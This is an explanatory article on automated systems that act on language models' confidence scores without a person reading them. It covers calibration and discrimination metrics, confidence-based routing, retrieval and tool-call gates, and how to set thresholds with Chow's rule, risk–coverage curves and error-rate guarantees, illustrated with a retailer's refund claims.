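# When software acts on an AI model's stated confidence and no person reads it

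## What does it mean for a program to act on a model's confidence?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can judge a case and also indicate how likely its judgment is to be right. People who use chatbots treat this confidence as advice, but many automated systems pass it to a program, which compares it with a threshold to choose the next step. The program may act on the answer, ask again, call a stronger model or pass the case to a person. The rule that makes the comparison is called a gate. Whatever receives the confidence and acts on it is called the consumer, which may be a program, another model or a person.

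Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that model outputs increasingly go straight to autonomous agents with no human reader. Usage data partly support this. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, reported that work sent through its programming interface needs a human in the loop less often than chat does, and that automated help with payments and billing is common there. The same report shows a sharp fall in the automated share of that traffic, so the trend is not steadily upward.

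A retailer that receives 1,000 refund claims a day might use a model to decide them. For each claim, the model gets the customer's message, the order record and the shop's refund rules. It returns a decision (pay or reject), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a few sentences of explanation. A program reads the decision and the confidence, while the explanation goes into a log file that nobody opens. If the confidence is 0.9 or above, the program sends the money or a rejection letter. Otherwise, it escalates the claim to a queue for an employee. If 800 claims score 0.9 or above, the system decides 80% of claims without an employee, and this share is called its coverage. The confidence applies to the decision, not to the strength of the customer's case, so a rejection at 0.95 goes out as automatically as a payment at 0.95. The 0.9 threshold is arbitrary here; the right one depends on how bad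 each kind of mistake is.

### From score to action

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence as Control*, a survey of systems that use confidence to steer behaviour, give a general scheme that fits the refund pipeline and a great deal else. A system is in some state, ξ, which covers everything relevant to the next step: the claim, the order record, the money left for further checks. In that state the system considers a unit, u, and attaches a score to it, κ(u; ξ). An optional transformation, T, adjusts the raw score. A policy, δ, takes the adjusted score and picks an action, a, and the action produces a new state:

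state and unit → score κ → adjusted score T(κ) → policy δ → action a → new state

Suppose the model returns "pay" for a claim with a confidence of 0.93. The retailer has checked old claims and found that decisions at 0.93 were right only 85% of the time, so its transformation replaces 0.93 with 0.85. The policy sets a threshold of 0.9 for automatic payment, so the claim goes to an employee. Without the transformation, the program would have paid the claim.

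A confidence score can apply to a decision, a token (one of the fragments from which a model builds its text), an answer, a tool call (an instruction to other software, such as a payment service) or the whole run of steps in a task. The distinction matters because the model may be right that a customer deserves a refund but wrong about the amount. A score of 0.95 on the refund decision does not measure whether the payment instruction that follows is correct.

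Li and colleagues define confidence broadly, as any signal of certainty that changes what the system does next. Examples include probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and scores from a separate checking model. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers' shift towards using uncertainty in this way. On this definition, a number shown on a dashboard is a confidence signal only if it also affects the system's behavior. Because the definition is so broad, the signals do not all estimate the same quantity, which Li and colleagues list first among their open problems. A threshold of 0.9 that works for one signal may be meaningless for another.

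### Stated and implied confidence

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its output, as a number, a label such as "high", or a phrase such as "I am fairly sure". Researchers often call it verbalized confidence. Implied confidence is certainty that the system infers from something other than such a statement.

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score. An LLM assigns a probability to each token it produces, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole output. This product shrinks as the output gets longer, so twenty tokens at 0.98 each give about 0.67. Developers often use the geometric mean instead, which in this case is 0.98. A system can also measure agreement by asking the same question several times and calculating how often the most common answer appears, though with five samples this score can only change in steps of 0.2.

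Implied and stated confidence can both be measured on the same transcript. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) scores AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools. It gives the model a transcript that ends at the agent's final action and asks whether the task succeeded. In the implied version, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "True". In the stated version, the model answers yes or no and adds the probability that this answer is correct. A "no" at 0.8 means a confidence of 0.2 in success, so a program that read only the number would mistake a likely failure for a likely success.

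These signals can disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities may match its accuracy while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that repeated sampling can reproduce a shared error with high confidence. If the model misunderstands the refund rules in the same way ten times out of ten, its answers will agree perfectly even though they are all based on the same mistake.

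Some outputs have no score at all. An earlier step in the refund pipeline might extract the purchase date from a receipt that reads 03/11/2026 and return 11 March, though the date could equally be 3 November. The date field looks the same as it would if the receipt had been unambiguous, and the gate has no score to compare with a threshold, so the program proceeds as if the date were certain. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) named this failure in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. An uncertain choice becomes a clean, executable object, which the next component treats as more reliable than it is.

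A program that checks only the form of a model's output will accept nearly all of it, including the wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract data into JSON, a standard text format for structured records. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced validly formed records about 99% of the time, but only about 80% of its individual values were correct. No model scored above 83% on ordinary text. The true rate of harmful errors is probably lower, because the test required exact matches ("United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American") and Singh and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. Newer models may also do better.

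### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches accuracy. For example, 90% of the decisions scored 0.9 should be right. It discriminates if right decisions tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the values. A score can have either property without the other. Suppose the retailer checks ten claims by hand and finds that the model decided seven correctly. Here are three sets of confidence scores that the retailer might have received for those claims.

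| Claim | Decision right? | Flat score | Inflated score | Informative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 7 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 8 | no | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 9 | no | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 10 | no | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
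| Expected calibration error | | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, because it is always 0.7 and the model is right 70% of the time, but it can't separate right decisions from wrong ones. A gate at 0.9 sends all ten claims to an employee, a gate at 0.6 acts on all ten, and every other threshold does one or the other. The inflated score ranks every right decision above every wrong one, but a gate at 0.9 still acts on all ten claims. Only a gate between 0.95 and 0.99 would make use of that ranking. With the informative score, the gate at 0.9 acts on six claims, all correct, and escalates four, including one the model got right.

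Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of cases grouped by confidence, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In the table, each distinct score has its own bin. Using different bins can change the result. If the confidence score for every case equals the overall accuracy, the ECE is zero, as the flat score shows.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) counts a tie as half a win, so the flat score gets 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

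The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The Brier score reflects both properties and is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The inflated score has a worse Brier score than the flat one, despite its perfect ranking, because each wrong decision at 0.95 has a squared error of 0.90.

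Researchers differ on which measure deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores what the numbers mean. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on it for nearly the same reason, since stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and this doesn't affect a measure that depends only on order. For a gate, which measure matters more depends largely on whether anyone has checked past cases. A retailer with a few thousand checked claims can correct the inflated score by moving the threshold or adding a transformation, but nothing will correct the flat one. A retailer with no checked claims has to take 0.95 at face value, so poor calibration directly harms its decisions. Model makers offer little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public documentation of nine recent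 model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### When no person reads the output

A model might return "pay" for a claim at 0.95, with an explanation that includes the words "order number not found, assumed to match an earlier purchase". An employee who read that would stop, but the gate checks only the number, so it pays the claim. The number also leaves out the reason for any doubt, which often determines the remedy. If the message is ambiguous, the remedy is to ask the customer, and if the model lacks some knowledge, it is to look something up.

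An unread pipeline also applies one rule to every case, whereas employees vary and some make exceptions. The official inquiry into Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising debts against welfare recipients, described business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The scheme was meant to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year, Information Age reported. Uniformity is not a fault in itself, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using one algorithm across a whole domain raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. It gives more weight to the objection that a single algorithm draws on less information than several different ones would. The same objection applies to the gate, because it decides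 without the information that employees used to notice.

Some errors are obvious to anyone who compares the outputs. In 2025 a US government team used an LLM script to pick out contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs for possible cancellation. ProPublica found that the script had valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. A person checking one contract might believe that figure, but would almost certainly notice it repeated 1,100 times in a list.

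Volume makes this kind of error worse. In the receipt-date example, suppose the model misreads 50 of the day's 1,000 claims in the same way, rejects them all as too old, and gets the other 950 right, with a confidence of 0.95 on every decision. The score is perfectly calibrated, since 95% of decisions are right, but all 50 wrongful rejections pass the gate. At that rate, there are 1,500 wrongful rejections after thirty days, possibly all from customers of the one supplier that prints the day before the month. Calibration is measured across all cases, so a model can be well calibrated and still fail one group every time.

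Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem with MiDAS, an automated fraud-detection system that long predates LLM gates. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings the state re-examined were wrong. The state re-examined only some of the cases, so that rate may not hold for all of them. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without the information it needed. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Some lost their homes. When claimants contested the accusations, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor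 the state could produce evidence to support the accusations.

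## Where do automated systems already use confidence this way?

Banks were using gates of this kind in the 1990s. Machines that read the amounts on cheques gave each reading a confidence score, accepted it if the score cleared a threshold, and otherwise sent the cheque to a human operator. Banks considered such a machine worth having once it could read half of all cheques with an error rate below 1%. Several US banks used one such machine from June 1996. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. Its predecessor also misread 1% but rejected 31%, so the new machine sent fewer cheques to operators while making about the same number of mistakes.

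The engineers estimated the probability that the best reading of each cheque was right by comparing it with all the other possible readings of the same cheque. They could not use the reader's raw scores for this, because a score that was good for one cheque might be poor for another.

IBM's Watson, a computer that beat human champions at the American quiz show Jeopardy!, used its confidence to decide whether to answer. A wrong answer on the show loses as much money as a right one earns, so a player who isn't sure may do better to stay silent. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reported that Watson got about 85% of questions right when it attempted the 70% it was most confident about, up from about 70% right at the end of 2008.

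Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, explain how Watson calculated its confidence in an answer. Hundreds of algorithms scored the evidence for each candidate answer. Watson added these scores, using weights learned from 25,000 old questions, and converted the total into a probability. It pressed the buzzer if the probability exceeded a threshold. A separate strategy component set this threshold based on the state of the game, and could simulate the rest of the game when the end was near. Many of today's gates use a fixed threshold instead.

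Ferrucci and colleagues also show how much a gate depends on discrimination. They compare two hypothetical systems that would each get 40% of questions right if they answered everything. The first has perfect confidence estimates, so when it answers only the half it is surest of, it gets 80% of those right. The second has meaningless confidence estimates and stays at 40% however few questions it attempts.

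### Passing a question to a stronger model

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system calls a more expensive one only if that answer fails a test. FrugalGPT (2023) used a separately trained scorer to predict whether each answer was right. AutoMix (2023) had the small model check its own answer before a router decided whether to call a larger one. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) instead trained the cheap model to produce the score as part of its output.

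Their method, Self-REF, starts by having the model answer a set of training questions. The researchers add a special "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one. They then fine-tune the model (train it further) on these examples, but block it from learning the wrong answers themselves. When the model later answers a new question, the system reads the probabilities of the two tokens at the end of the answer and calculates:

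confidence = P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident))

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. A routing program then compares the confidence with a threshold. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the program returns the small model's answer to the user. Otherwise it sends the question to the larger model and returns that model's answer.

Chuang and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. They measured what share of questions had to go to the larger model for the cascade to match that model's accuracy. A lower share is better, and at 100% the gate has no benefit because every question goes to the larger model.

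| Source of the score | MMLU (57 subjects) | OpenbookQA (science) | GSM8K (maths) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Token probabilities after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Stated confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |

Stated confidence did badly partly because the model kept repeating a few favourite numbers, which left the threshold little to work with.

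Better scores on the usual measures did not guarantee better routing. On MMLU, the fine-tuned token probabilities had a better Brier score than Self-REF, 0.21 against 0.32, but needed more than twice as many calls to the larger model. This is possibly because a router needs to predict whether the larger model would do better, while the Brier score only measures predictions of whether the small model is right. If both models would get a question wrong, passing it to the larger one costs money without producing a correct answer.

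The savings also shrink when the questions differ from those used in training. After training on OpenbookQA, the small Llama model had to pass 70% of MMLU questions to the larger model, compared with about 40% after training on MMLU itself. That would raise an operator's bill for the larger model by about 75%, though Chuang and colleagues call it a slight degradation. They calculated these shares from measured results, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold before knowing how the cascade will perform.

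### Looking something up when unsure

Many LLM systems can search a collection of documents and add what they find to the model's prompt. Searching before every sentence is slow and can bring in irrelevant text, so some systems search only when the model seems unsure. An early example is FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model drafts its next sentence, and a program checks the probability of every token in the draft. If every probability is above a threshold, the program keeps the sentence. If any is below it, the program uses the draft to search for documents, and the model rewrites the sentence with those documents in its prompt.

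Suppose a shop's assistant drafts "You can return headphones within 30 days" and gives the token "30" a probability of only 0.3. The program would search for the returns policy before the customer saw anything. Checking each token separately matters because an average can mask a single low probability. If a 20-token sentence has nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.3, the geometric mean is still 0.93, so a program that searched only when the mean fell below 0.9 would miss the doubtful token.

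A rule like this won't trigger a search if the model is confident about the wrong number of days. It may also trigger an unnecessary search, since a token can have a low probability merely because the same thing could be worded in several ways. Li and colleagues also describe retrieval systems that use confidence to rank passages, filter them or decide when to stop searching.

### Holding back a tool call

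A wrong tool call can do damage that a wrong sentence can't. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove a file called slash.txt, and the agent writes a command that would erase the user's entire filesystem. The paper's method, MICE, scores the call after the model writes it and before it runs.

An LLM processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can extract a provisional output from each one. MICE measures how similar these provisional outputs are to the final tool call, on the idea that a call that took shape gradually deserves more trust than one that changed abruptly in the last few layers. A small classifier combines these similarities with the call's token probabilities to estimate the chance that the call is right. Subramani and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,500 examples covering 50 tools. MICE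 needs access to the model's internal layers, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

The agent runs the call if the estimate exceeds a threshold and otherwise does nothing. The threshold depends on how much a wrong call loses compared with what a right one gains. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9, because ten calls at that confidence would bring, on average, nine gains of 1 and one loss of 9, which cancel out. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 0.5, and if the loss is a ninth of the gain, it is 0.1.

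The raw token probabilities of three small Llama models were badly calibrated, with a smoothed expected calibration error of 0.18 to 0.31. MICE cut this to between 0.03 and 0.05, but two much simpler methods, which just adjust the raw score to match past accuracy, did about as well.

The methods differed when the agent had to decide whether to run a tool. At the 0.9 threshold, both simple methods earned an average of zero, the same as an agent that never runs a tool. Subramani and colleagues found that MICE's advantage over them grew as the penalties for wrong calls increased, though one of its two main versions also earned zero at 0.9. As with the flat score for refund claims, good calibration doesn't help at a strict threshold if the score is rarely high enough to pass.

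### Filtering code-review comments

Automated code reviewers use a confidence threshold to avoid wasting programmers' time. In 2025, Anthropic released a review plugin for Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, several agents examine a proposed change to a program and list possible problems. The tool scores each problem from 0 to 100 for confidence that it is real, discards those below 80 and posts the rest as a comment for the programmers.

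People see only the findings that pass this system's threshold. If the tool posts a false alarm, a programmer can complain, but if it gives a real bug a score of 70, it drops the bug from the review and nobody learns that the tool found it. User feedback will therefore tend to push the threshold up, even when the tool is already discarding too much. A team could correct for this by occasionally reading a random sample of the discarded findings.

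### A gate at 0.9, worked through

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of decision models, which return probabilities over fixed options for software to use. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, first gives each option a probability without any written reasoning. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, the system returns that option. Otherwise, the same model reasons in writing and produces a second set of probabilities. The system then averages the two sets, weighting the second 0.75 and the first 0.25.

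In one test case, the model had to apply a company's rules on exporting data to a request for eight records that were under a legal hold. Its first probabilities were 0.567 for escalating to a person and 0.408 for approving the request, so the gate triggered reasoning. In 159 tokens, the model worked out that the rule on legal holds did not apply to exports of fewer than 100 records, and its probability for approval rose to 0.995. The weighted average of the two approval probabilities was 0.75 × 0.995 + 0.25 × 0.408 = 0.848, and the system correctly approved the request.

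Zhuang and colleagues ran the model on 7,800 test items and reported its accuracy for the items on each side of the gate. The bottom row of this table follows from their figures.

| | Share of items | Right on first pass | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 39% | 96% | 96% |
| Sent to reasoning | 61% | 57% | 93% |
| All items | 100% | 72% | 94% |

The second step raises overall accuracy from about 72% (0.39 × 0.96 + 0.61 × 0.57) to about 94% (0.39 × 0.96 + 0.61 × 0.93). Reasoning corrected 1,783 wrong answers and changed 94 right ones to wrong. Roughly 120 wrong answers scored 0.9 or more on the first pass, so they went out without further checks.

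Most users would probably see a gain of less than 22 points. The items come from DecisionPivot, a test that StartLux designed around decisions that need calculation or careful application of rules. On 2,986 other examples, which resembled the model's training data, the same gate raised accuracy by only 2.5 points.

The averaging step also keeps the confidence of every corrected answer below 0.9. If the model's first answer was wrong, the right option had a first-pass probability of at most 0.5. Even if reasoning raises that option to 1.0, the average is at most 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. A second program that acted only at 0.9 or above would therefore send all 1,783 corrected answers to a person, although they are right. Zhuang and colleagues also found that calibrated scores can become unreliable once a system selects answers by score.

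### How common are unattended gates?

Surveys offer only rough evidence of how many companies let automated checks trigger actions without human review. In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 people about how their organisations test AI agents (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% either let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated evaluation alone or were building towards this within a year, down from 75% in July. Only 32% already allowed it in August, for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

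Since 16% of the 140 respondents had no autonomous agents, the 56% amounts to only about 66 people. The July and August surveys also reached separate groups of volunteers. Among people with the final say over AI purchases, the figure dropped from 88% to 61%, so the fall isn't explained by the August group including more of them. VentureBeat reported that an earlier round of the survey had put the share at two-thirds, possibly calculated from a different set of respondents. It seems safer to conclude that many companies are interested in removing human approval than to infer a trend from three samples.

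The survey also covered a different kind of gate from the one in the refund example. An automated evaluation is often a set of tests, or a second model's assessment, that determines whether a new version of an agent goes live. It may run once per release, whereas the refund gate runs on every claim, and it need not involve any confidence the agent states about its own work. The 56% is therefore not an estimate of how many companies act on stated confidence, although an evaluation score that controls a release would count as a confidence signal under Li and colleagues' broad definition.

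An agent can pass such an evaluation and still behave badly afterwards. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% reported at least one case in the previous year where an agent or LLM feature passed the tests and then failed in front of customers.

Two surveys by software vendors suggest that full automation is still uncommon. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reported that people verify 69% of AI agents' decisions and that 13% of organisations use only fully autonomous agents. Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, found that 74% of organisations were confident their testing would catch a failure serious enough to affect live systems, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocks every bad release. In the other organisations, a failed test does not always stop a release, so a harmful change can reach customers unless a person stops it.

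## How should the threshold be set?

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with the effort of checking. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the office-machine maker Burroughs, worked this out in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on cheques, and gave the rule its usual form in 1970. Ashok Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. Chow weighted each kind of outcome separately because some mistakes are more serious than others. Reading a four as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a nine, presumably because nobody would take an asterisk for part of an amount.

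### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision on a refund claim costs the retailer $100, an employee's review costs $5, and a right automatic decision costs nothing. Assume for now that employees never make mistakes. If the model's decision has a probability p of being right, acting on it costs 100 × (1 − p) dollars on average, while escalating it always costs 5. Acting is cheaper when

100 × (1 − p) < 5, which means 1 − p < 0.05, or p > 0.95

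In general, the program should act when the chance of error is below the cost of escalation divided by the cost of an error. For this retailer, the threshold is 0.95, not the 0.9 used so far. Acting on a decision at 0.92 confidence would cost $8 on average, $3 more than a review. If correct decisions also cost something, such as a fee for the model, Chow's formula subtracts that amount from both the cost of escalation and the cost of an error before dividing.

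The threshold can also vary from claim to claim. If a wrong decision costs about as much as the refund, the threshold should be 1 − 5/40 = 0.875 for a $40 claim and 0.995 for a $1,000 claim. A single threshold would send too many small claims to employees and too few large ones.

Researchers who test language models usually express the costs as a penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive the threshold from the expected score:

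p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which means p > λ/(1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule, with gains and losses measured relative to escalating the case for review. A correct automatic decision saves the retailer $5 and a wrong one loses $95. The loss is 19 times the gain, so the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. The tool-call thresholds in MICE come from the same formula.

Other researchers start with the threshold and work back to the points. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, so answering is worth p − τ on average and pays off when p is above τ. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes printing a threshold t in a test's instructions, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

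### Computed and tuned thresholds

The reasoning above assumes that the score is a true probability. Suppose the retailer sets its threshold at 0.95, but the model is right about only 85% of the claims that score above it. Each automatic decision then costs an average of $15 in errors, compared with $5 for a review. If 800 claims a day score above the threshold, the retailer loses $12,000 a day on them, while employees could review them all for $4,000.

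Gaps of this size are common, at least in smaller models. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open models on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, but their error ranged from 3% on the easiest dataset to 80% on the hardest.

Wang and colleagues found the same problem with better-known models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They applied the λ/(1 + λ) threshold to the models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more. This worked better than letting the models decide when to answer, but all ten models still averaged less than the zero a program would score by never answering.

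Chow's rule tolerates some miscalibration because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If a claim's true probability is 0.97 and its score is 0.99, the retailer's program still does the right thing. Separate thresholds can help when the errors differ between kinds of decision, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found when classifying satellite and aerial images. A retailer whose model is more overconfident about rejections than about payments could set a higher threshold for rejections.

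The alternative is to choose the threshold that works best on cases someone has already labelled. **Computing a threshold from costs requires calibrated scores, but tuning it on labelled cases only requires scores that rank right decisions above wrong ones.** *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) picked the threshold that earned the most points on a small set of labelled questions, then used it on the remaining questions.

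If a company tunes its threshold this way, recalibrating the scores first doesn't help. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can't improve the trade-off between errors and abstentions. Calibration is still useful if costs change often or differ between claims, because the company can compute a new threshold for each cost without checking more cases.

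Costs can also be hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. A company might find it easier to set a maximum error rate, or a minimum coverage if it only has enough employees to review 300 claims a day. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that these two goals and Chow's lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by expected loss and accepts those below a cut-off, and that only the position of the cut-off differs.

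The threshold needs a rule for cases that fall exactly on it, which matters for models that state the same few numbers repeatedly. Franc and colleagues accept a random share of these tied cases, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does much the same in its comparisons.

### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate among the cases a system decides automatically changes as it decides more of them. Suppose the retailer checks 2,000 old claims by hand and sorts them by the model's score, highest first. It then calculates what the program's error rate would have been if it had decided the top 400 automatically, the top 800 and so on, with employees reviewing the rest.

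| Decided automatically | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Error rate in the last 400 added | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 4 | 1.0% | 1% | $8,400 |
| 800 | 40% | 12 | 1.5% | 2% | $7,200 |
| 1,200 | 60% | 28 | 2.3% | 4% | $6,800 |
| 1,600 | 80% | 80 | 5.0% | 13% | $10,000 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 240 | 12.0% | 40% | $24,000 |

Here is the curve turned on its side, with one mark for each half a percentage point of error:

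```
Coverage   Error rate among automatic decisions
   20%     ##  1.0%
   40%     ###  1.5%
   60%     #####  2.3%
   80%     ##########  5.0%
  100%     ########################  12.0%
```

The cheapest option in the table is to decide 1,200 claims automatically. The retailer can find this cut-off without knowing whether a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being correct, because it used the scores only to sort the claims.

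Chow's rule applies the 5% limit to each claim's chance of error, not to the average across claims. In the table, the top 1,600 claims have an average error rate of exactly 5%, but deciding them all automatically brings the total cost to $10,000, the same as having employees review all 2,000 claims. The last 400 of these 1,600 claims have an error rate of 13%, so deciding them automatically costs $5,200, while reviewing them would cost $2,000. A company that wants to save money therefore needs an average error rate well below 5% on the claims it decides automatically.

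The best possible curve comes from a score that ranks every right decision above every wrong one. The retailer could then accept 1,760 claims (88%) without a mistake. A useless score would give an error rate of about 12% at any coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls the distance between the real curve and the best possible one the selective classification gap. At 80% coverage, the retailer's gap is 5 percentage points. Some of this gap may be impossible to remove, for instance if two claims look identical but only one customer is telling the truth.

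### Guaranteeing an error rate

A cut-off that did well on 2,000 old claims may do worse on new ones, partly because the retailer chose it for its results on the old ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, accounts for this. The user supplies labelled cases, a maximum error rate and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The retailer might supply its 2,000 claims, a maximum error rate of 5% and a failure chance of 10%.

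1. The method sorts the claims by score and tries the middle score as a threshold. This accepts 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong, an error rate of 2%.
2. It calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It looks for the rate b at which a sample of 1,000 would contain 20 or fewer errors only very rarely. The search will make 11 such checks, so each check gets an eleventh of the 10% failure chance, or about 0.9%. The equation is

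   Σ (from j = 0 to 20) C(1000, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(1000 − j) = 0.1/11

C(1000, j) is the number of ways to choose which j claims are wrong. The solution is b = 3.3%. This is below 5%, so the method tests a lower threshold, which accepts 1,500 claims. Of these, 60 are wrong (4%), and b is 5.4%, which is too high. The method then tests a threshold halfway between the two, which accepts 1,250 claims with 32 errors. Here b is 3.8%, so the next threshold is lower again. The method keeps halving the interval until all 11 checks are done, and ends with a threshold that accepts between 1,250 and 1,500 claims.

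The retailer can then be 90% sure that the true error rate is no higher than the final value of b. The other 10% allows for the chance that the claims it checked happened to be unusually easy.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier that was about 94% accurate. They used around 5,000 labelled images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, and allowed a 0.1% chance of failure. With a maximum error rate of 1%, the system answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a maximum of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

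The guarantee holds for any score, but a bad score makes the system refuse more often. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026), a model kept its errors below a 20% limit by refusing 30% of programming tasks when it used the paper's own score, and over 80% when it used a score based on token probabilities. A system that never answers meets any error limit, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes about its own guarantee. That paper uses conformal risk control, a related group of methods that also use labelled cases to choose a threshold with a bounded error.

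Some targets are out of reach without heavy abstention, however good the score is. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the target is α. The best a gate can do is to fill the abstained cases entirely with errors, so the share of abstentions must be at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

The retailer's model is wrong on 12% of claims, so a 5% target means escalating at least 0.07/0.95 = 7.4% of them. Kotte recommends doing this calculation before anything else. On his hardest question-answering dataset, where the models were wrong 80% of the time, a 10% target would require abstaining on at least 78% of questions.

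### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies a guarantee of this kind to language models that act as judges. Developers often have a model compare two answers and pick the better one, because having people do it is slow. Jung and colleagues wanted the model's choice to match that of the majority of human raters at least, say, 90% of the time.

Jung and colleagues' system first sends each comparison to a small model, Mistral-7B. If that model's confidence is below a threshold, the system uses GPT-3.5, and then GPT-4 if necessary. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. Each model has its own threshold, which the researchers set using 500 comparisons that people had already judged.

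One method tests possible thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, and stops as soon as one fails. Each test can then use the full 10% failure chance instead of a fraction of it. For the retailer, a threshold with 60 errors in 1,500 claims would have a bound of 4.7% rather than 5.4%, so it would pass if all the stricter ones had passed.

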